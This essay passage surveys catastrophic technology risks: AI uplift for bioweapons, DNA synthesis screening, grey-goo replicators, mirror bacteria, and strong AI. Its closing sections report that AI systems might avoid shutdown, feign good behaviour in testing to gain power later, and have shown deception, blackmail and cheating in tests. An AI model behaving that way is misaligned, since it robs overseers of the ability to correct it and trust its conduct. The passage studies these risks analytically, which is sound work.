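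The worrying cases that have come to light involve scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for biology that might have contributed to weapons, and it blocked those users voluntarily (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Trials with novices can't show how much AI would help people like these.

### Forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters, how likely people are to cause an epidemic that kills 100,000. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year. Their median rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed AI had gained certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If these rates stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in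 ten years would be 3 per cent at the lower rate and 14 per cent at the higher.

Most of the forecasters thought that AI would not surpass people on the virology test until after 2030, but it had already done so when they were asked, as reported in an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. It is probably too hasty to conclude that the experts' reasoning now implies a risk of 1.5 per cent, because they treated a high test score as a sign of real help in the laboratory, and the trial with novices suggests that the connection is weaker than it looks. Very rare events are also hard to forecast, because there are hardly any past cases against which to check anyone's accuracy.

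GovAI reached similar numbers for lone attackers by a different method. It assumed that AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. Under those assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which GovAI equates to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the added probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion deaths is more than 800 times higher.

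### From millions of deaths to extinction

An epidemic that killed 99 per cent of humanity would leave about 80 million people, more than lived on Earth for most of human history. To leave fewer than a thousand, it would have to kill all but one person in eight million. People on remote islands, in submarines and at polar stations might never meet the disease, and some of those who did would have unusual genes or immune systems that might protect them. Diseases that kill quickly tend to give their victims less time to infect others, but a disease can be infectious long before it is deadly.

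History suggests that societies can survive enormous losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet European states and cities carried on. Diseases from Europe, along with war and enslavement, caused much heavier losses in the Americas, but many of the peoples they struck still exist. A modern society might be more fragile because its power grids and supply chains need workers, so hunger and disorder could add to the deaths. On the other hand, people now know how infection works, which medieval Europeans did not.

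Animals provide the best evidence that disease can cause extinction. A skin fungus has probably wiped out about 90 amphibian species since the mid-twentieth century. Most of these species had small ranges, however, and unlike humans, they could not quarantine themselves.

Known pathogens are unlikely to cause human extinction, since humanity has already survived them or their relatives. Someone who wanted to kill everyone would probably need something new, and AI still seems a weak substitute for the rare experts such work requires. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, about catastrophic risks. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause either a catastrophe or human extinction. These forecasts were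 made before chatbots were widely used, so they are better evidence of how hard it is to cause extinction than of how likely an attack has become. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that immune systems might fail to recognise, could be an exception to much of this reasoning.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check who the customer is. If a sequence matches, a person reviews the order and can ask for an explanation or refuse it. Many of the larger companies have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

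Voluntary screening leaves gaps. A company that doesn't screen saves money and may attract customers who want to avoid questions. Each company sees only its own orders. Databases are better at recognising known threats than new ones, and laboratories can buy machines to make DNA themselves. Bostrom proposed that a few closely monitored companies synthesise DNA for everyone else, so that nobody else would need a machine.

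Governments have been slow to require DNA suppliers to screen their orders. In 2024 the United States government told institutions with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that do. In May 2025 a presidential order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace those rules, and the deadline passed without a replacement. The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025. In September 2026, Gounder was still describing gaps in American DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research. Harvard's Belfer Center has recommended a central system to check orders from different companies together, and a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment.

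Screening seems worthwhile if the forecasts are reliable. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts estimated that the risk would fall close to its level without the new AI abilities if major economies made screening mandatory and developers kept their best models private and protected them against misuse. Keeping the best models private will be difficult if others release similar ones soon afterwards.

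### Detection, clean air and vaccines

If an attack happens, detecting it early means there are far fewer cases to deal with. If cases double every five days, an outbreak noticed 30 days sooner has a 64th as many. Hospitals notice a new disease only once enough people are ill with something unusual, which can take a long time. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. The alternative is to routinely check sewage and air for genetic material, including sequences that nobody has seen before. The Belfer Center recommends funding this across the United States, including in rural areas.

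Vaccines alone would probably arrive too late. Chinese scientists published the genome of the covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. The international vaccine coalition CEPI wants to cut that interval to 100 days. But if 1,000 people had the disease at the start and cases kept doubling every five days, there would be a billion cases by day 100. Slowing the spread so that cases doubled every 20 days would reduce that to 32,000, and a vaccine could still protect almost everyone.

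Cleaner air could slow an epidemic substantially. If each patient infects two others on average, the epidemic shrinks once precautions prevent more than half of those infections. Suppose that better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light prevent 40 per cent of infections, and that masks prevent 30 per cent of the rest. Each patient then infects $2 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.84$ others, and cases halve about every 20 days. A disease that spreads twice as easily would still grow, so essential workers would need stockpiles of much better masks.

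Cleaning the air, unlike developing a vaccine, doesn't require knowing which pathogen is coming. It would work against a natural or engineered virus that spread mainly through the air, and it would prevent ordinary colds and flu in the meantime. The main obstacle is fitting the equipment in schools, offices and trains before the outbreak starts.

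## Could self-replicating machines or mirror bacteria be built?

Infectious diseases have limits because some hosts resist them and others are never exposed. Something that copied itself, could grow almost anywhere and couldn't be stopped by any immune system or predator would escape those limits. People have imagined two such replicators, tiny machines and bacteria made of mirror-image molecules, but nobody has built either.

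### Assemblers and grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular assemblers, machines small enough to hold single molecules and press them together in chosen places. He thought they could build almost any stable structure. Cells already contain something similar, the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins one at a time according to genetic instructions.

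A single assembler would be too slow to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley calculated in 2001 that a machine forming a billion chemical bonds a second would take about 19 million years to make 30 grams of material. Useful manufacturing would need enormous numbers of assemblers, and the obvious way to get them was to have assemblers copy themselves. Drexler imagined one that took 1,000 seconds to make a copy. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth. If they could use living things as raw material, a few escaped machines might destroy the biosphere within days. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario.

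The danger from a self-replicator depends less on how fast it can double than on what would stop it doubling. The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, weighs about a trillionth of a gram and can divide every 20 minutes. At that rate, one cell's descendants would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours. This hasn't happened in billions of years because bacteria run out of food, and viruses and other microbes kill them.

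In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to estimate what would stop self-replicating machines from eating the environment ("ecophagy"). He considered how fast they could disperse, which chemical elements they would need and how living things would resist them. His most useful limit was waste heat. He assumed that turning living matter into machines would take about 100 million joules per kilogram. Replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would then need about 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster ones would give off more heat and be easier to notice.

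A rough calculation supports him. The dry mass of all living things is about $10^{15}$ kilograms, so consuming it would release about $10^{23}$ joules. Over 20 months, that is about a hundred times the rate at which people now use energy. If it took only a week, the heat would be released faster than the Earth absorbs energy from the sun.

Heat might still give a late warning, since a population that keeps doubling releases half of its heat in the last doubling. If the machines doubled every month and satellites noticed them at a thousandth of their final heat, there would be ten months left, which would help only if somebody had a defence ready. The programmer Hal Finney, whose reply circulated as *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), had several concerns about Freitas's paper but thanked him for bringing numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities.

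Drexler had suggested a shield of other small machines as a defence, but Joy objected that the shield might itself attack the biosphere. Freitas and Merkle answered in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that giving up the research would be worse. They expected a ban to fail and to slow mainly the responsible groups who would otherwise work on defences.

### Could assemblers work?

Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible for two reasons. To control a reaction, a machine would need to hold every atom near the reaction site, but its "fingers" would themselves be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough of them. The fingers would also stick to the atoms they were moving.

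Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In his designs, a tool holds one reactive molecule and brings it to the right place, where it reacts by ordinary chemistry. Enzymes and ribosomes show that this much is possible. In a December 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, so an assembler that relied on them could never make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler said that his assemblers would be dry and mechanical. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended.

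Drexler seems right about the fingers, since Smalley was attacking a machine nobody had proposed. But Smalley's later objection is harder to dismiss. Ribosomes are molecular machines that make proteins in water, but that is far from proof that dry machines can make nearly anything. Only experiments can show whether enough reactions would work, and with few enough errors. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or range of reactions that such systems might achieve.

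Even if assemblers are possible, the people building them have little reason to make the dangerous kind. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler described a factory in which the molecular tools are fixed in place, take their instructions from outside and run on purified chemicals. Such a factory could make the parts of a second factory, so output could still grow exponentially, but no part of it could leave and use plants as raw material.

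A free-living replicator would also have to find and digest varied food, move about and carry its own instructions, none of which would help a manufacturer. So Phoenix and Drexler thought that grey goo was very unlikely to happen by accident, and that somebody would have to design it on purpose. They worried more about factories that could quickly make huge numbers of ordinary weapons.

### Forty years of slow progress

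In 1989 physicists at IBM spelled the company's name by pushing 35 xenon atoms into place with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. In 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing described a quantum processor that stores information in nine phosphorus atoms and two electrons. The same kind of microscope helped place the phosphorus atoms in silicon. The method is very precise, but it takes a large machine in a vacuum chamber to place a small number of atoms.

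Chemists have got further by letting molecules assemble themselves. They fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins by computer. In 2013 a team in Manchester made a small molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order. It took hours to form each bond, while a ribosome joins more than ten amino acids a second. None of these devices is a general-purpose assembler or could copy itself from raw materials.

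This record is weak evidence that assemblers are impossible, because few people have tried to build one. The US government has spent more than $40 billion on nanotechnology since 2001, but nearly all of it went on materials, electronics and medicine. The record is better evidence that assemblers aren't easy to build, because nobody has found a simple way to do it in 40 years, even though thousands of laboratories work at this scale.

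AI could make the next 40 years quite different. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They list nanotechnology among the dangers this might bring. They expect progress to speed up most where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, and less where experiments are slow or expensive.

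Assemblers would need both. If a project needs $T$ years at today's pace, and a share $a$ of that is thinking and simulation that AI speeds up by a factor $s$, while laboratory work speeds up by a factor $k$, it will take

$$T' = \frac{aT}{s} + \frac{(1-a)T}{k}.$$

Suppose assemblers are 50 years away at past rates of progress, with half of that time spent on thinking and half on laboratory work. If AI made the thinking ten times faster but the laboratory work only twice as fast, the wait would fall to 15 years, 12.5 of them spent on laboratory work. Nobody knows whether 50 years is close to right, so the calculation is more useful as a warning against extrapolating from the past than as a forecast.

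### Why handedness matters

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Living things overwhelmingly use left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA. Bacterial cell walls contain some right-handed amino acids, but no known organism uses the opposite forms throughout.

Chemistry doesn't seem to favour either set of mirror-image molecules. A bacterium with every molecule reversed should work exactly like its ordinary counterpart if its food is reversed too. But evolution could not produce one from existing life. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that evolution works in small steps, and it would have to reverse all of an organism's complex molecules at once.

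The normal and mirror-image forms of a molecule behave differently when they meet other handed molecules, just as left and right hands fit differently into a right-hand glove. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and they cut up foreign proteins with enzymes that fit only the normal form. Drug designers already use this to their advantage, because mirror-image proteins tend to last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026). The same properties would be alarming in mirror bacteria because the bacteria could reproduce.

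Outside the body, viruses and amoebae limit bacterial populations. A virus that infects bacteria must use its host's machinery to copy itself, which it could not do in a mirror cell. An amoeba might swallow a mirror cell but struggle to digest it.

### The warning of December 2024

A few people saw the danger of mirror life long before others took it up. Smith's *Opening remarks* (2025) to a National Academies workshop quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* arguing that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life. The letter urged anyone planning to make mirror life to think this through before starting.

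Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. The 38 scientists who signed the paper in *Science* included two Nobel laureates. Some had been working towards mirror life themselves, including the first author, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota. A 300-page technical report accompanied the paper.

They feared that mirror bacteria could cause fatal infections in people, animals and possibly plants, while spreading through soil and water as an invasive species. Infected hosts would release more bacteria into the environment, which would infect more hosts. The reasons for thinking that disease won't cause human extinction may therefore not apply to mirror bacteria. Isolation protects people from a disease they catch from one another, but much less from one that lives in the soil and also kills crops.

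Two of the authors, writing for Think Global Health, put mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away. Two large obstacles remained. Scientists couldn't make mirror versions of all the parts a cell needs, and nobody had started up even an ordinary bacterium from non-living parts. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and another of the signatories, thought mirror bacteria were "probably quite some ways off", and *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives a wider range of 10 to 50 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, November 2026) still gave 10 to 30 years. Either the remaining work had hardly shrunk in two years or people were repeating the original figure.

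AI may help with the missing parts, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that experts expect it to. Under the assumptions used for assemblers above, AI would cut a 20-year wait to six years.

### Could mirror bacteria feed and spread?

The most obvious doubt about mirror bacteria is that they would starve. Most food in nature has the wrong handedness for them, and ordinary microbes would compete for the rest. *Microbial Primer*, an overview of mirror bacteria, says the first ones would probably be fragile and survive only in carefully controlled laboratory conditions. But some nutrients, such as ammonium, have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can also use a surprising number of right-handed amino acids, so a mirror version could probably use some of the left-handed ones found throughout nature. The primer also says that making a fragile mirror cell hardier would be far simpler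 than creating the first one.

A bacterium doesn't need to grow fast if hardly anything kills it. Let $g$ be the rate at which a population grows by division and $d$ the rate at which its cells die. Starting from $N_0$ cells, after time $t$ there are

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{(g-d)t}.$$

Ordinary bacteria often divide quickly and die about as quickly. Viruses alone kill about a fifth of the ocean's bacteria every day. Suppose a mirror population grew by 5 per cent a day and lost only 2.5 per cent. It would double every four weeks, which is extremely slow for bacteria, but it would still grow nearly 800-billion-fold in three years. If it grew by only 2 per cent a day and lost 2.5 per cent, it would die out. The disagreement about food is therefore about whether the growth rate $g$ exceeds the loss rate $d$ in enough places, and a sceptic can reasonably say that in most places it might not.

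Nobody can test this on a real mirror bacterium, but symmetry allows some indirect tests. How well an ordinary bacterium grows on mirror-image food should show how well its mirror twin would grow on ordinary food. Tests of immunity are less conclusive because scientists can study the body's response to mirror proteins but not to a whole mirror cell. Ireland reports that the immune system might detect and attack such bacteria even though antibodies wouldn't work against them. This partial defence might protect only some species.

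Existing antibiotics would also work less well against mirror bacteria, according to simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*. But by symmetry, a mirror-image antibiotic should kill mirror bacteria just as the normal drug kills normal ones. Doctors could save patients with it if manufacturers made enough, but nobody could apply it to every forest and field.

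Other critics, including several scientists, called the warning a dangerous distraction from risky virus research happening now, according to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made some of the largest mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror cell was still a long way off and that research on mirror molecules should continue. The signatories also support research on these molecules, which can't reproduce.

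In *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, McCarty and Moorhouse accept that the risks of mirror bacteria are uncertain and conclude that it is best not to find out. That seems right, mainly because we would lose little by not making them. Chemists can make mirror-image drugs without mirror organisms, so even a modest chance of disaster outweighs the benefit of making the bacteria.

### How firm is the restraint?

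Most scientists who have spoken publicly about mirror life agree. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. By July, GCBR Organization Updates (2026) had listed a joint statement from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that such organisms "should never be created". By then the British government had also promised to work towards identifying and reducing the risks.

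None of this is binding. The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing mirror bacteria as weapons, since it covers biological agents of any origin, but it permits peaceful research. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, whose four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and a senior Chinese scientist, is drafting recommendations on where to set limits. Some people would rather manage the work than stop it. At an American workshop described in the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), more than 125 participants discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, rather than whether the work should be done.

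Accounts also differ on whether anybody is still trying to create mirror life. The two writers in Think Global Health knew of no scientist who still had that long-term goal, and Ireland found no active projects, though the EU, the United States and China had all funded some, a few as recently as 2019. But *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) reports that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a viable mirror cell. Both could be true if those laboratories have since dropped that goal.

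Research that nobody wants to stop is a harder problem. Some biologists are making longer mirror molecules for medicine, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both would leave a determined group with much less to do to build mirror bacteria. The UK Government's *Mirror life* (2025) summarises a meeting at which experts considered the risks along the whole path from cell components to self-replicating cells. Any boundary on that path will be partly arbitrary, but the WHO suggests that complete mirror genomes or sets of proteins could be key enabling technologies, which makes them natural places to stop.

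So far the restraint has required almost no sacrifice, because nobody could have made a mirror bacterium anyway. It will be harder to maintain once a well-equipped laboratory could make one within a few years and some government suspects a rival of trying. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life even then, and to start by working with China. They also argue that secrecy wouldn't work, because the materials and skills are spread around the world.

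### Machines and mirror cells compared

Mirror bacteria are the more credible of the two dangers. The existence of ordinary bacteria nearly proves that their mirror images could live, so the remaining problem is how to make one, which would be very difficult. There is no comparable example for a free-living, self-replicating machine, and engineers have not even shown that the chemistry would work. The evidence of harm is also better for mirror bacteria because it includes laboratory work on real mirror molecules, while the case for grey goo rests on calculations about machines that nobody knows how to design.

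Grey goo might be easier to anticipate than mirror life, because factories that used molecular tools would probably come first and anyone could watch that industry develop. Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warning signs of mirror life, and it might already be too late for containment once the first experiment succeeds. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes detecting mirror organisms by the twist of the light they emit, much as Freitas hoped to detect replicators by their heat. That might help to contain a laboratory leak, but finding mirror bacteria in a river would mean that prevention had already failed.

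Neither technology is easy to build at present, so neither fits Bostrom's type 1. The first mirror cell would be closer to type 0, in which well-meaning scientists could cause a disaster by mistake. Mirror bacteria could become type 1 afterwards because, according to an article in Think Global Health, removing built-in safeguards from an existing mirror bacterium would take only moderate training.

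If the estimate of 10 to 30 years is correct, mirror bacteria will become possible between 2034 and 2054, about 80 to 100 years after biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Physicists went from discovering fission to testing a bomb in less than seven years. A century is a long warning by comparison, but a species might need much longer than that to settle a second planet.

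## Is strong AI easy to reach, and does it make other dangers easier?

Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody had demonstrated such a system by December 2026, but the best models were much closer to it than most experts had expected a few years earlier. Strong AI could itself ruin a civilisation. It could also make pathogens, replicators and other weapons easier to develop, and the difficulty of developing them has so far been the main protection against them.

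### What AI can do in December 2026

In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In the same month Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. The best models also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

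AI does worse when no program can check the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents, models that work through many steps on their own, the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent worked on one question and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The papers' authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

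The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The models were better at finding faults in research than at fixing them. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those systems found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study.

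Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and already had their own answers to the questions. A repeat of one test with another company's model gave similar results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The companies that made these two models have since released stronger ones.

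Mathematics is more forgiving than experimental research because a proof checker can often reject failed attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on 372 of them, fewer than one in ten. That is a very good result if someone can filter out the failures, but a researcher who was wrong nine times in ten about which experiments to run would be much less useful.

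### Why most forecasts were too slow

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected it to solve about 13 per cent by June 2022 and about 50 per cent by 2025. A Google model solved 50 per cent in June 2022. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that score in July 2025.

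AI researchers also changed their minds quickly. Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly asked them when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2022 the typical answer was a 50% chance by 2060, and in 2023 it was a 50% chance by 2047.

Forecasters have also been far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took almost 40 years to come true. When recent forecasts about mathematics were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress, but future ones could overestimate it.

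People probably made the recent errors because they expected each ability to need its own breakthrough. Engineers instead found a general method. They train a large network to predict text, then reward it for good answers, particularly on tasks where a program can check them. Amodei and his co-founders at Anthropic were among the first to document "scaling laws", the finding that performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and training.

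The computing power also grew faster than cheaper chips alone would have allowed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth in computation for the largest training runs at about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while the amount a dollar buys grows about 1.35 times a year. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy 20 times as much computation after ten years, while the largest training runs would use more than three million times as much. Most of the difference came from developers spending more, which would have been hard to predict from the history of computer chips.

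Spending can't grow like that for ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in early 2025 that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they met limits on power and other inputs. Growing 4.5-fold a year, they would get there in about six years. Progress towards strong AI could slow before then if fixing the agents' poor judgement about research takes a new idea rather than just more computation. The last few years give little reason to count on this, since people said similar things about AI's failures at arithmetic and programming.

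### What evolution can tell us

Before capable models existed, people argued that strong AI must be feasible because blind evolution had produced human intelligence, and engineers can do better than blind search. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that this argument leaves out observer selection, the problem Tegmark and Bostrom had found in the safety case for colliders. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life, everyone who wondered about the question would live on a planet where it had evolved.

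Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved memory and tool use, although our last common ancestor with octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived more than 560 million years ago. Our own existence didn't guarantee that other lineages would evolve these abilities, so this part of the path to human intelligence was probably not extremely hard. But octopus intelligence may work in a way that evolution couldn't have developed into human-level intelligence.

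Timing gives another clue. Call a step "hard" if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence needs $n$ such steps in a row, and a planet is habitable for a total time $t_0$, then among the planets where intelligence does appear, the share where it has appeared by time $t$ is approximately

$$\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^n.$$

People appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. If intelligence requires seven hard evolutionary steps, the share of planets where it appears this early is $(4.5/5.6)^7$, or about 21 per cent. With a hundred steps, it is about one in three billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and probably no more than one of them fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If the brain of a chimpanzee-like ape was most of the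 way to ours, engineers have less reason to expect a great barrier just below human level.

Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, you should favour theories on which more observers like you exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, whatever the fossils show. But if you initially give any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers like you, the same assumption makes you certain that there are. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find such conclusions objectionable.

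They doubted that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Simulating roughly $10^{25}$ animal neurons over a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take about $10^{37}$ operations a second, if each neuron needed 1,000 operations per simulated second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed $10^{16}$. At the rate ordinary computers were then improving, closing the gap would have taken about 140 years.

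Engineers got much of the way to strong AI by a different method. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, roughly $10^{19}$ times fewer than that rerun of evolution. It took so much less computation partly because the model learned from text that people had already written. A civilisation with no large store of digital writing might find strong AI much harder to build, but any civilisation that has used computers for a few decades will probably have such a store.

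The recent record is therefore better evidence than evolution about how hard AI is for a civilisation like ours. Our existence required intelligence to evolve, but it did not require capable AI to follow within 80 years of the first electronic computers. Our species got this close to strong AI before settling a second planet, though one case can't show that other civilisations would be as quick.

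### Chips, prices and copies

The ideas behind modern AI are mostly public. In 2017, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, the kind of network that most leading models use. The main expense is computing, as it was fissile material for the first atomic bombs. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan a combined capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, according to figures Fortune published in October. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

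Governments can limit who builds the most capable models because they can count data centres and restrict chip exports, and a small group can't build a frontier model in secret. But these controls have gaps that nuclear controls don't.

The first weakness of limiting chips is that training gets cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by about two thirds each year. If that continued, and chips also kept improving at the rate above, a training run that cost a billion dollars would cost about a million dollars five years later. By contrast, a fission bomb always needs kilograms of fissile material. A limit on chips can therefore delay the spread of a particular ability, but to prevent that spread it would have to get much tighter every year.

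Trained models also get cheaper to use. MacAskill and Moorhouse found that the price of matching the performance of GPT-3.5, a model from late 2022, had fallen 500-fold in under three years. Prices also vary widely between models of the same generation. In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis scored Meta's Muse Wonder at 44 on its index of AI ability and Muse Ember at 36, but Muse Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task.

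Companies also release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and in December 2026 they were some months behind the leading closed models. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months.

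Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer copy abilities without repeating all the work. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

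The most capable open models are still too big for a home computer. In *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. That estimate relies on standard tests, which probably overstate the ability of small models because developers tune them to do well on such tests. The lag is likely to be longer for long, messy work. Even a three-year lag would be very short compared with the eight decades for which governments have kept plutonium scarce.

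But a home computer can run only one or a few copies at a time. Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working together, which would need an enormous number of chips. So the chokepoint works much better against a secret research programme run by AI than against a person who wants one competent AI adviser.

### AI as the destructive technology

AI could ruin a civilisation if its developers lost control of it. A system with goals its developers didn't intend might pursue them more effectively by gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, and a sufficiently capable system might manage to do both. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that such a system could behave well in testing to gain power later. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of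 advanced AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad.

Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI models seek power. He thinks its proponents mistake a neat theory for proof, and that real models are messier, with many human-like tendencies learned from their training text. But developers have already seen deception, blackmail and cheating in tests, and he worries that a very capable system could develop strange behaviour that is persistent and destructive, whether or not it involves seeking power.

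The best recent outside check is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This is only partly comforting, because that protection will weaken as models improve.

One developer's mistake could be enough to cause loss of control, even if the technology never spreads. In Bostrom's terms, this is a type 0 vulnerability if everyone sincerely misjudges the danger, and type 2a, like the safe first strike, if developers see the danger but hurry because a rival might build the technology first.

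People could also misuse AI deliberately. Shortly after OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, somebody set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It achieved nothing and may have been a joke. Amodei also fears that a dictator or a company could use a strong AI to seize power, even without wanting to destroy anything.

None of this shows that everyone would die. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each stage between a failure and extinction needs its own evidence, including why people couldn't intervene and why scattered survivors couldn't recover. They treat permanent disempowerment separately because it might involve no disaster. People could hand over one decision after another to AI until they had no realistic way to take them back. That would be an existential catastrophe, but it might never meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation,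 since it could happen during an economic boom and without any deaths.

### AI as an accelerator

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that the argument about losing control of AI distracts people from a more basic problem. The physical world may contain "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies that could kill most people, and a superhuman AI would be very good at finding them. It might discover in a few years something that people would have taken centuries to find, or never found. This danger remains even if the AI does exactly what its users want.

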